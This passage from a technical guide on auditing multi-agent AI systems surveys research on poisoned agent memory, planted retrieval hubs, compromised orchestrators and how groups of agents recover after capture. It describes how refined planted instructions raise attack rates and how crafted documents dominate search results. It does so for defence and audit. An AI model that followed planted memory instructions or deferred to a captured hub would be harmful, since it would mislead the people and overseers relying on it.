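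Final results can hide this problem. In another set of flat runs, every run succeeded, although 97.2% had accepted faulty evidence along the way. The log therefore needs to record which reports the orchestrator accepted, whether anything other than the worker's own statement supported them, and which reports never arrived. Mao and colleagues found that a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks in one harness and only 20.0% in another, even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator asked for.

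It also matters who can contradict the orchestrator and whether they can do it in time. Mao and colleagues looked at tasks in which all four subagents had responded and contradicting evidence had arrived. The risk spread in 13.4% of these tasks when the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% when it came afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, its harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

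The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from its own model family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. A reviewer built on the same model as the orchestrator may therefore be a poor check, even if it has a different name and role.

Workers can contradict an orchestrator only if their instructions allow it. Huang and colleagues told every agent in a linear system that it could challenge the messages it received. With a faulty coder, the system's score rose from 43.3 to 70.7, close to the 76.2 it reached with no faulty agent. They did not test this with a faulty orchestrator, which would be harder because workers tend to treat its messages as instructions.

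An auditor can run that test directly. The easiest way, without running several orchestrators in parallel, is to replace one of the orchestrator's instructions with a wrong one and see whether any worker objects. If one does, the auditor should check who receives the objection. If it goes only to the orchestrator, the node being tested still makes the decision, so someone else needs to be able to read the objection and stop the action.

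## Assessing shared memory and widely retrieved documents

A document is a stubborn agent because it can't respond to objections, whereas an orchestrator may change an instruction after a worker objects. But a document has no influence until a model reads it. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* that outside text can affect a retrieval system's answers only after the search step adds it to the model's context. A text's reach therefore depends on the rule that selects what each agent reads.

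### A file that every agent reads

The simplest rule is that every agent reads the same file on a schedule, as Moltbook's agents did. Each agent installed a set of instructions on joining, including one to keep fetching the file. Willison (2026) reproduced this instruction in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* on 30 January, when the interval was at least four hours, and warned of what could happen if someone compromised the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of the files that the interval changed to 30 minutes on 5 February. The change gave the file no new readers, but a harmful edit or its correction could now reach every active agent in about half an hour instead of four hours.

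The archived copies also give some idea of how much the agents followed the files. Around 1 March, a new version discouraged agents from posting merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just four days after the change and has no comparison group. An earlier set of limits on new agents cut their average first-day actions by 88%, but the platform's software may have enforced those limits whether or not the agents read them.

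The position of an instruction in the files also seems to have mattered. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist they followed at each visit. Even then, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, so the fall in posting is stronger evidence for checklists.

A single Moltbook post had far less reach than the instruction file, because it influenced only the agents that opened it. But all the posts were stored in one database, and *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how anyone on the internet could read and change it. Wiz reported the problem on 31 January 2026. It edited a live post as a test but reports no change to the instruction file. The database also held login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, which would have let an outsider post as any of them. Moltbook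 blocked outside edits at 00:44 UTC on 1 February, more than an hour after its first fix had secured some of the private data, and finished the repairs at 01:00. Fortune (2026) covered the findings the next day, and Wiz credits another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, with discovering the flaw independently.

The incident shows why a map needs a node for the store as well as one for each entry. Each entry has its own readers, and most entries influence very few tasks. Whoever can write to the whole store influences all of those tasks, so the store's node needs an arrow to every entry. An auditor who examined only the most popular posts on Moltbook would have missed that write access to the store gave control over all of them.

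### From a written entry to an action

Most agent memories are more selective than a file that everybody fetches. An entry has to get through four steps before it affects a later task:

1. Writing: at the end of a session, the agent or its memory software records some of what happened.
2. Storing: the software may summarise the record, link it to others, merge it with them or delete it.
3. Retrieving: when a new task begins, the software selects the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the agent's context.
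4. Acting: the agent reads those entries and follows or ignores them.

An entry can be stopped when it is written, stored or acted on, but its influence multiplies at retrieval, because the software can return it for any number of later tasks. Suppose an agent reads a false note that invoices should go to a new address. It may send one invoice to the wrong place if it has no memory, but may do so every month if it keeps the note. If the agent then records what it did, the error's influence multiplies again because the store now holds two entries that support it.

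*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps in five memory systems. The researchers built 155 sequences of sessions from office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In each run, a harmful instruction appeared once in something the agent read, normally during its first task. Every later task started with a fresh context, so the instruction could return only through memory. They then checked whether the memory system had stored the instruction, which later tasks retrieved it, and whether the agent carried it out.

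The share of later tasks affected is a simple product:

share affected = share that retrieve the instruction × share of those in which the agent acts on it

The table gives the results for the 93 trajectories that stayed within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. The last column shows the results after the researchers refined the wording of the instruction for each memory system.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Agent acted, when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Affected, refined wording |
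|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | Layers of memory | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | Graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

The instruction influenced later tasks in all five systems, but the systems differed in the stage at which they tended to block it. Mem0 and Graphiti had almost the same overall rate for different reasons. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and it often left the instruction out. When Mem0 did store it, later tasks retrieved it about as often as with A-MEM. Graphiti nearly always stored the instruction but returned it for only a third of later tasks. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the instruction word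 for word, but its search returned only relations extracted from the session, and these omitted the instruction.

Refining the wording mostly made the agent more likely to act on the error once it was retrieved. With Letta, the share of later tasks in which the error was retrieved rose from 65% to 72%, while the share of those in which the agent acted on it rose from 24% to 64%. A memory system that looks fairly safe against a clumsy error may therefore be much less safe against a persuasive one. The refined wording also worked on three other models. Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models, and A-MEM and Memora had consistently high rates.

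Agents can follow the instruction in a bad text more often in later tasks than in the session where they first read it, so a test that ends with that session would miss most of the harm. With the refined wording, agents using A-MEM carried out the instruction in 19% of the sessions where they first read it and in 44% of later tasks. For Mem0, the figures were 10% and 21%.

Averages can also hide how the harm is distributed. With the original wording, Letta's agents acted on the instruction at least once in 17% of runs, compared with 25% for Graphiti's, yet Letta had twice as many affected tasks. Letta's failures were more persistent, which fits its design, since it shows the agent some core memory in every session. In trajectories that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect faded over time in the other four systems, but in Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks even after more than 30 sessions.

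These rates come from memories that started empty, so the instruction had little competition. In another 31 trajectories, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. Memora then had the highest share of affected tasks, at only 5%, and Letta had none. The harmless entries made the instruction harder to retrieve, much as honest neighbours dilute the influence of a stubborn agent on a leaf. But Memora's agents still acted on the instruction at least once in 45% of runs. Letta went from the worst of the five to the best, which is a good reason not to choose a product from any one of these tables. An auditor should test a memory that is about as full as the real one.

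MemoryDojo tests one agent's memory, but in a shared store, more later tasks can draw on each entry. If ten agents share a store and each does 20 more tasks, one bad entry has 200 chances to cause harm. At the rates in the table for the original wording, it would affect about 42 tasks with A-MEM and 16 with Graphiti. These figures are illustrative, because several agents would fill the store faster and might correct one another. The benchmark's planted instructions were always harmful, so it doesn't measure how much a correct entry would help.

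### Stores that agents rewrite

In a store that agents rewrite, an error can shrink or grow, and the averaging model shows what makes the difference.

Suppose that agents update a wrong entry in rounds, and that each update replaces a share r of it. The agents' own evidence is correct, but their reports also follow the entry with susceptibility ψ. Finally, suppose that writing a report down multiplies the confidence of any error in it by g, where g = 1 means no change. Then

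next error = current error × [1 − r(1 − gψ)]

If gψ is below 1, the error shrinks. With r = 0.2 and g = 1, it halves about every ten updates when the agents' susceptibility, ψ, is two thirds. It halves about every four when ψ is 0.2, because the agents bring in more of their own evidence. If the agents only repeat what the store contains, ψ is 1 and the error never shrinks. If gψ is above 1, the error grows until the entry is as wrong as it can be. For agents with a susceptibility of two thirds, this happens when writing increases confidence by more than half (g is above 1.5).

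Some evidence suggests that g can be above 1. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in another. The agent's stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made agents rely on the claim less. Lin and colleagues also warn that software that condenses a bad entry into a general lesson may give it higher priority in later searches.

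The copies that agents make are a further problem. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which a later task retrieves the original bad entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves an entry that a later session created or rewrote. Among tasks that retrieved the instruction, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one such later entry with the original wording and 37% to 63% with the refined wording, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original entry would have left those later entries in place. Lin and colleagues also describe a study of agents that learn skills from their own past work. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

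Rewriting can also remove a bad entry, as Mem0 did in about 39% of runs, but it can lose correct information too. In the tests with earlier conversations, Mem0 answered 64% of questions about them correctly, the lowest score of the five systems, compared with 77% for A-MEM. Those runs all contained a planted instruction, and five systems are too few to establish a trade-off. The equation does predict one, however, because when the agents' own evidence is wrong, a correct entry loses its accuracy at the same rate as an error would have faded.

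A memory store that agents rewrite is a poor place for a fact that should stay fixed, such as a refund limit. It suits information that the agents can check against something outside the store, such as whether a tool still works. To find out whether a particular store tends to strengthen or weaken false statements, an auditor can enter a harmless one in a test copy and run ordinary tasks. After each round, the auditor should record how confidently the statement is worded and how many entries repeat it.

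### Why search returns some documents so often

Document search usually uses embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The system computes an embedding for the query and returns the k items whose embeddings are closest to it.

An item's k-occurrence is the number of queries that return it among their top k results. If a refund policy is in the top five for 47 of 100 test queries, its k-occurrence is 47 for k = 5. The average depends only on the size of the test:

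average k-occurrence = number of queries × k ÷ number of items

*MINER* (2026) gives an example from image search in which 8,231 queries each retrieved ten of 3,248 images. On average, an image was retrieved for about 25 queries, but one was retrieved for 212, and 1.6% were never retrieved. The number of places in the results is fixed, so a hub always takes some from other items.

Popularity only partly explains hubs. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) shows that they also arise from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a point in a space with one dimension per number. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points become more alike relative to their size, and most points end up at a similar distance from the centre of the data. A few points are somewhat closer to the centre, so they are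 closer on average to all the others.

This advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose points are drawn from a normal distribution, and one lies two standard deviations closer to the centre than a typical point. According to the formulas that Radovanović and colleagues use, this central point is closer to the other points than the typical point is, by an average of about 0.6 in three dimensions and almost 1.0 in 100. Distances from the typical point vary by about 0.85 in both cases. In 100 dimensions, the advantage therefore exceeds this variation, which is enough to put the central point among the nearest neighbours of a great many points.

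They measured the result by skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and rises as a few items score far above the rest. For 10,000 random points of this kind, the skewness of the k-occurrences was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Real data usually has fewer independent dimensions than its embeddings have numbers, so its hubs tend to be weaker than those among random points. It also forms clusters, and its hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of the whole collection. A general document about refunds may therefore be a hub only for questions about refunds.

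Hubs also occur in text. Of the 50 real data sets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, a collection of 2,000 film reviews had the most skewed k-occurrences. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 web passages and counted the top ten results for each. That made 69,800 results in total, so at least 30% of the passages could not appear. With one method of condensing a passage into an embedding, 97% never appeared, and about 2,550 passages accounted for all the results. *HypRAG* presents this method as an especially bad one, but it shows how much a technical choice can concentrate influence, even when few designers would think of that choice as assigning influence.

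Some of this unevenness is legitimate. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) argue in *T-Retrievability* that some documents are relevant to more questions than others. They ran about 101,000 real queries on 8.8 million passages with five search methods and measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all passages are equally easy to find and approaches 1 if a few fill nearly all the search results. The coefficient ranged from 0.39 to 0.47 over the whole collection, but averaged only 0.28 to 0.31 within groups of similar queries. The highest overall figure came from a traditional keyword method, so replacing embeddings with keywords would not necessarily spread influence more evenly.

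### Planted hubs

An attacker can create a much larger hub than any that arises naturally. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) added one crafted image to a gallery of 5,000 and searched it with 25,000 captions. The crafted image was the top result for more than 21,000 captions (about 84%), while the most common natural hub was the top result for only 102. In an influence graph, the crafted image would be a single source with arrows to most of the system's tasks.

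That experiment searched for images, and Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks more powerful than those limited to text, but text attacks are still a concern. *TROPT* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added harmful passages to a collection of about 8 million. At least one of these passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of 62 new queries on the chosen subject, depending on the search model. Because all the queries concerned one subject, the test does not show that a text can be retrieved for most unrelated queries, as the image was.

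An attacker can also aim a harmful document at a single question. Sung and colleagues added five targeted documents for each of 623 queries and found that a standard score for the quality of the top ten results fell by 40% to 62%, depending on the collection and the search method. They measured only the search results, not how often a model would have repeated the false content.

A document aimed at one question need not be a hub. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports adding 100 such documents to a collection and running 100 unrelated queries, none of which returned any of the documents in the top five. Their k-occurrence on a general set of queries would be close to zero, although each could still determine the answer to the question it was written for.

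### Auditing an index by counting retrievals

An auditor can look for hubs in an index, the searchable store of a collection's embeddings, by running many queries and counting how often each item appears in the top k results. The queries should come from the system's logs where possible. In a multi-agent system, these are the queries the agents write, which may differ from what users type. Adding some random queries from every part of the collection helps cover subjects the logs miss. The auditor should also count results after any final re-ranking, since those are what the agents read.

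*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that does this. The tool compares each item's count with the median, which a few extreme hubs barely affect. It also checks whether queries on many unrelated subjects return the item, whether small changes to the queries remove it from the results, and whether it has near-duplicates.

In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the tool flagged the top-scoring 0.2% of items and caught nine of the ten. Flagging 0.4% caught all ten, along with ten harmless items. In a collection of financial texts with five planted hubs, flagging 0.1% caught all five with no false alarms. These results slightly overstate how well the tool would do in a real audit, because the number of flagged items was either equal to or twice the number of planted hubs, and a real auditor doesn't know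 how many hubs to expect.

Flagging a fixed percentage also creates a lot of work at larger scales, since 0.2% of a million documents is 2,000 items to review. Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary web passages and found that none of the flagged ones scored above 10, while the planted hubs in their smaller tests had scored between 13 and 17. Reviewing only items that score above 10 would have produced no false alarms in that scan. But they planted no hubs among the million passages, so the scan doesn't show how many the tool would have caught there.

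The tool can miss hubs that are confined to one subject. The researchers tested this by planting ten such hubs in a collection with 15 harmless items that were hubs for queries of every sort. When the tool searched the whole collection and flagged the ten highest-scoring items, all ten were harmless hubs. When it used only queries on the relevant subject, it caught all ten planted hubs. The planted hubs had scored far above ordinary items even in the first scan, but the list was too short to include them.

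Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, reached a more encouraging result with 100,000 financial, scientific and medical texts. They flagged any document that would enter the top ten for about four or more of 5,571 test queries, rather than flagging a fixed number of documents. At the setting they chose in advance, this count across all subjects caught every planted hub, including those aimed at one subject, and separate counts for each subject caught no more. This is apparently because text embeddings mostly point in similar directions, so a document that moves closer to one subject's queries also moves closer to the rest. Pathak and Sharma expect exceptions for subjects isolated from the rest of the collection. In a harder test, where the hubs had to be made of actual words rather than just an ideal point in the index, the count across all subjects caught 91% on average.

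Both results favour using a threshold rather than a short list, and scanning isolated subjects separately. For example, a company whose collection has a small legal or medical section should scan that section with queries specific to it.

But a lower threshold also flags more harmless documents. Pathak and Sharma's test flagged 86% of the strongest natural hubs, compared with about 1% of documents chosen at random. At those rates, it would flag roughly 1,200 of the 100,000 documents, most of them harmless hubs already in the collection. Counting alone can't distinguish a planted hub from a natural one, so someone has to read the flagged documents and check where they came from.

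Natural hubs are worth checking anyway. The refund policy in the complaints system was one, and if it were out of date, it would do as much harm as a planted document with the same readers and weight. An auditor should therefore use the count to decide which documents to check first, and judge each one by whether its content is right.

Narrowly aimed documents need a different check, because no threshold on a general retrieval count will find them. The auditor can list the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as who may approve a large refund, search for each one in several wordings, and read every result. Fifty questions, with four wordings each and five results per wording, produce at most 1,000 passages, and far fewer once the auditor removes repeats.

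## Estimating the damage when a trusted hub is compromised

A retrieval count measures how many tasks a document reaches, but not how much harm it would do if it were wrong. The harm also depends on what its readers would believe without it. An estimate therefore has to compare the outcomes with a sound hub, a compromised hub and no hub.

### The same hub when sound, absent and compromised

Suppose a stubborn hub sits at the centre of a star. Each leaf has a prior belief of 0.7 in the right answer and a susceptibility of 0.6. A sound hub holds the right answer at 1, and a compromised hub holds it at 0. By the formula for settled opinions, which Abedini and colleagues prove for this kind of star, each leaf ends at

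0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × hub's opinion

This gives 0.88 with a sound hub and 0.28 with a compromised one. Without a hub, the leaves read nobody and stay at 0.7, so a sound hub adds 0.18 and a compromised one subtracts 0.42. The table also gives the results for leaves with a prior of 0.4.

| Leaves' prior | Sound hub | No hub | Compromised hub | Gain if sound | Loss if compromised | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
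| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 60% |

The hub has the same influence in both rows, since switching it from 1 to 0 lowers every leaf by 0.6. But leaves with a prior of 0.7 gain less from a good hub and lose more from a bad one.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the leaves' prior belief in the right answer, ψ their susceptibility and c the chance that the hub is compromised. A sound hub adds ψ(1 − p) and a compromised one costs ψp, so the hub raises the average belief if

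(1 − c) × ψ(1 − p) > c × ψp

The ψ cancels. Multiplying out the brackets leaves 1 − p − c + cp > cp, so the condition is

c < 1 − p

The break-even chance of compromise is one minus the leaves' prior belief, so listening to the hub helps only if it is right more often than the leaves would be without it. The leaves' susceptibility changes how much they gain or lose, but not the break-even point.

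Leaves with a prior of 0.4 on the right answer lean towards the wrong one. If each leaf acts on the answer it thinks more likely, they all act wrongly without a hub, and an uncompromised hub makes the majority right. The hub is then worth having as long as its chance of compromise is no more than 60%.

Counting correct answers instead of averaging beliefs can change the break-even chance of compromise. Suppose the leaves' prior on the correct answer is 0.7 for 80% of questions and 0.4 for the other 20%. A sound hub corrects the 20% they would get wrong, while a compromised hub makes them wrong on the 80% they would get right. The break-even chance is therefore 20%, compared with 36% for average belief. It equals one minus the leaves' accuracy instead of one minus their average prior, and accuracy is much easier to measure.

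Susceptibility matters again when we count right and wrong answers. In this example, at a susceptibility of 0.2, a sound hub raises a leaf from 0.4 to 0.52, which corrects its answer, while a compromised hub lowers a leaf from 0.7 to 0.56, which leaves its answer right. Both results are only slightly above the 0.5 threshold.

### Time and stakes

For a hub in constant use, c is the share of tasks that agents carry out while the hub is wrong, so how long an error goes unnoticed can matter as much as how often errors occur. A document that stays right for 12 months on average, and is then wrong for two months before anyone notices, is wrong 14% of the time. If errors last six months, that rises to 33%, and the hub in the first row of the table is no longer worth having.

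The measured weights can be used to estimate roughly how much damage a single incident does. In the invented complaints system, the refund policy appeared in 47 contexts for every 20 complaints and had a weight of 0.4. If a wrong rule in the policy went unnoticed for 200 complaints, agents would read it about 470 times and change their output about 188 times, counting only direct effects.

Two adjustments make the rule stricter. If the sound hub is itself only 90% sure of the right answer, the break-even chance for a prior of 0.7 falls from 30% to 22% (1 − 0.7/0.9). And if each unit of belief lost costs k times as much as a unit gained is worth, the break-even chance is

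(1 − p) / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10 and a prior of 0.7, this is only 4%. A large k is realistic when an attacker can wait for the most valuable decision.

### What the formula leaves out

A stubborn hub ignores correction. If the compromised hub instead had a prior of 0, the same susceptibility as the leaves, and read their reports, the leaves would settle at 0.44 instead of 0.28. But a sound hub that listened to its leaves would bring them only to 0.81, so the break-even chance would still be 30%. The practical advantage of a hub that listens is that its workers may end the error sooner, which reduces c.

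Designers also tend to tell workers to defer to the hub. At a susceptibility of 0.9, the leaves settle at 0.97 with a sound hub and 0.07 with a compromised one. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found that a small language model became more likely than not to accept a plausible claim after three endorsements from experts, but needed about nine from unreliable sources. Deferential workers are also less likely to report an error, which raises c.

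The rule assumes that agents follow a wrong hub as readily as a right one, but language models may not. If their susceptibility is 0.6 to a sound hub and 0.3 to a compromised one, the break-even chance of compromise for a prior of 0.7 rises to 46%.

A company may also use a hub as the standard for judging its other workers, measuring how strongly they believe the hub's answer. When the hub in the first row becomes compromised, that measure falls only from 0.88 to 0.72, while belief in the right answer falls from 0.88 to 0.28. If the company then replaces the workers who disagree most with the hub, it removes the ones who were right, and the average prior falls too.

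### Which claims rest on the model alone

Abedini and colleagues tested only wrong hubs, so the benefit of a sound hub and the break-even rule come from the equations alone. The exact figures of 0.88 and 0.28 were also calculated, not measured.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) also provides evidence against the averaging model itself. Dhayalkar measured how eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed a stated probability after reading a peer's. Some updates landed outside the range of the two opinions and some moved away from the peer, neither of which a weighted average can produce. The averaging model predicted single updates reasonably well but wrongly predicted where whole groups would end up. In simulations of 10,000 agents, four of the eight language models drifted to confident belief in false claims regardless of the network.

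The close fit that Abedini and colleagues found came mostly from much larger models, so the equations may suit some models and not others. Dhayalkar's measure, algebraic connectivity, describes how well connected a whole network is and doesn't test the effect of one agent's position. Even so, the drift means that leaves who talk among themselves may not stay at 0.7 without a hub, so an auditor should measure that case instead of assuming it.

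### Capture compared with failure

A failed hub stops sending anything, while a captured hub keeps sending the wrong thing. In the first row of the table, the leaves fall from 0.88 to 0.70 when the hub fails and to 0.28 when it is captured. The drop from capture is 0.60, more than three times the drop from failure. In general, it is 1/(1 − p) times as large, where p is the prior, so with a prior of 0.9 it is ten times as large.

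The best-known work on losing hubs is about failure. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) removed nodes from two kinds of simulated network and measured the average length of the shortest route between two nodes. Each network had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, a few hubs had very many links, while in the other, most nodes had about the same number.

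In the network with hubs, removing 5% of nodes at random didn't change this length, because most of them had few links. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled it, and removing about 18% in the same way broke the network into small fragments. The network without hubs broke up at about 28%, and it made little difference whether the researchers removed nodes at random or started with the best connected.

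Real networks were even more sensitive to the loss of their hubs. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, losing 2.5% of nodes at random had no effect on the average route length, but losing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The network broke up when about 3% of its nodes were removed, starting with the best-connected. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7%.

These results concern whether messages can get through, not whether they are true. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, also limits its discussion of robustness to the removal of nodes and links. Capturing a hub removes neither, so Albert and colleagues' measure shows no damage to a network whose largest hub has started to send false instructions.

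The break-even calculation has the opposite gap because it counts lost advice as the only harm from a missing hub. If an orchestrator fails, its workers may get no assignments, which can do more damage than a wrong belief on one question. Such a failure is usually obvious, though. A monitor that checks whether the hub is responding will detect it, but will miss a captured hub that still responds.

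### Do beliefs recover after repair?

In the averaging model with priors, the leaves recover once the hub is repaired. If each leaf keeps half its weight on its current opinion, the remaining error halves every round. The leaves go from 0.28 to 0.58, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.84, and approach 0.88. If the designer removes the hub instead of repairing it, the leaves return to 0.7. Without priors, removing the hub doesn't help, because the leaves have already adopted the error and nothing pulls them back.

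Abedini and colleagues kept their attacker in place to the end, so they did not test recovery, but Magistrali and Shani (2026) did in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*. Twelve agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. They met in random pairs, earned points for matching and remembered their last five meetings. The researchers then made six of the twelve always choose "dismiss". They counted a group as captured once at least 75% of the honest agents had chosen "dismiss" at the end of three rounds in a row.

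Three remedies were tested after capture, with four runs each. The second column counts the runs in which the honest agents' average probability of dismissal ended within 0.05 of that run's level before the attack.

| Remedy | Runs back near their starting level | Runs captured again later |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the attackers with new honest agents | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Make the attackers honest but keep their memories | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
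| Remove the attackers, leaving six agents | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Every run left the captured state within nine rounds, and the average for each remedy returned to about its normal level. The relapses may be partly chance, since small groups fluctuate more and some groups of twelve met the definition of capture without any attackers. The researchers also followed the removal runs for longer, although the relapses came after 48 to 56 rounds, about when the other runs ended. Four runs per remedy are too few to rank the remedies. When Magistrali and Shani repeated the replacement test with eight runs, only four ended near their starting level.

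The length of the attack made little difference in the main scenario. With eight runs for each length, the average probability of dismissal after recovery was 0.529 following five rounds of pressure and 0.531 following thirty.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a group recovers from the influence of stubborn agents depends on the question. Fifty agents repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. On a question about gender classification, 35 stubborn agents reversed the group's position, and it stayed reversed after they left. On a question about energy sources, the group returned to its original position even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

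The difference comes from how strongly agents follow the majority. De Marzo and colleagues fitted each agent's probability of choosing the first opinion with

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, h is the model's own bias, and β is its tendency to conform. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. Where the curve is steepest, a 10-point rise in an opinion's share raises an agent's probability of choosing it by about 10β points. A reversed position can therefore last only if β is above 1 and the bias against it is small enough:

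|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Suppose agents choose the right opinion 70% of the time when the others are evenly split. With β = 1.5, a group pushed to the wrong side returns to the right one after the pushing stops, but with β = 2, about 93% of its agents can stay wrong. More than 60% of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma 3 27B met the condition for a lasting reversal.

This also explains why the alert groups recovered. In Magistrali and Shani's fitted model, a 10-point rise in dismissals by others raises an agent's own probability of dismissing by at most about 9 points, so an error shrinks each time it passes through the group. The uncertainty range for that estimate extends just past 10 points, so their data do not firmly rule out a lasting reversal. In the averaging model with priors, the figure is 10ψ points, which is always below 10. That model always predicts recovery,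 so an auditor shouldn't rely on this prediction for agents that conform strongly.

Banerjee and Moghaddas found an even more persistent consensus among 30 agents discussing the next day's temperature. They slowly raised the share of permanent believers and then lowered it to zero, and the group stayed in full agreement. The gap between the pressure needed to create a belief and the pressure needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claims. The main model had only 3 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results for implausible claims.

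Any agent could meet or see any other in both the alert experiment and the opinion-pair experiment, so neither had a hub. The prediction that leaves recover once their hub is repaired is therefore supported only by the model.

### Conventions and stored conclusions

Once committed agents overturn a convention, the new one is likely to last even if they leave, because each agent now gains by matching the others. Passaro and colleagues began their runs with every ordinary agent remembering only one word, which is close to the state a successful takeover leaves. Except in 15 conditions, all with Llama, that convention held unless committed agents pushed against it. The evidence is indirect, because they did not withdraw the committed agents after a takeover.

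Restoring the old convention may therefore require agents committed to it, though usually fewer if the models preferred it to begin with. When committed agents were placed at random in the network with large hubs, the median share of them needed to overturn GPT-4o's preferred word was 15.4%, compared with 9.0% for the other word. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 37.1% and 14.1%.

Stored text can make an error permanent in a simpler way. If a leaf saves its belief of 0.28 and uses it as the prior for its next session, repairing the hub brings the belief back only to 0.71, and removing the hub leaves it at 0.28. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, therefore both replaces the attackers and corrects the replies of the agents they have influenced.

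In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when only the source is repaired. An assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions based on them. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. The assistant then answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when the outdated conclusions stayed in memory, compared with 99.6% when the conclusions were removed. The longer the researchers waited to correct a fact, the more conclusions the assistant had based on it, and the less correcting the fact alone helped.

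Chae and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact needed repair. Whenever the assistant stored a conclusion, they asked a language model which memories supported it. Following those links later led to 95% to 100% of the outdated conclusions. This works only if the evidence still exists. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) points out that a correction has nothing to act on when a memory has kept a conclusion but dropped its source.

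Agents are less reliable at cleaning up by themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then told each agent in general terms to repair its memory. In 56.1% of the cases where the false memory had taken hold, the agent removed or neutralised it and kept all the memories it was supposed to keep. Switching the memory system changed this rate by up to 41 percentage points.

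Restoring a backup avoids having to find each error, but here too capture is worse than failure. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that either of two kinds of backup could undo ordinary corruption, but when an attack also destroyed the agent's own backups, only storage beyond the agent's reach survived. Restoring also discards legitimate changes made since the backup, so the damage from a compromise includes that lost work as well as every decision based on the error, before and after its discovery.

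## Protecting hubs and reducing their influence

A hub with less influence does less damage if it is compromised, so it needs less protection. Designers should therefore remove influence that serves no purpose before adding test questions, access controls and hardened parts.

### Removing influence the hub does not need

In the star from the damage estimates, each leaf has a prior of 0.7 on the right answer and a susceptibility of 0.6, and a compromised hub brings it down to 0.28. Suppose the designer lets each leaf also read the original evidence, which supports the right answer, and gives the hub only half of the leaf's attention. The leaf then settles at

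0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.58

and keeps the right answer. With evidence this good, any cap on the hub's weight below about 63% is enough.

A weak second source helps much less. If the evidence supports a belief of only 0.5, a compromised hub still lowers the leaf's belief to 0.43, while a sound hub raises it to 0.73 instead of 0.88. The cap then removes most of the hub's benefit without preventing the error.

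Designers can't set a language model's attention directly, so they have to apply a cap through the software that fills the model's context. That software can limit how many passages come from one document, or show the workers' evidence next to the orchestrator's summary. If the hubness detector flags a general document, splitting it by subject should reduce the number of queries that return any one part.

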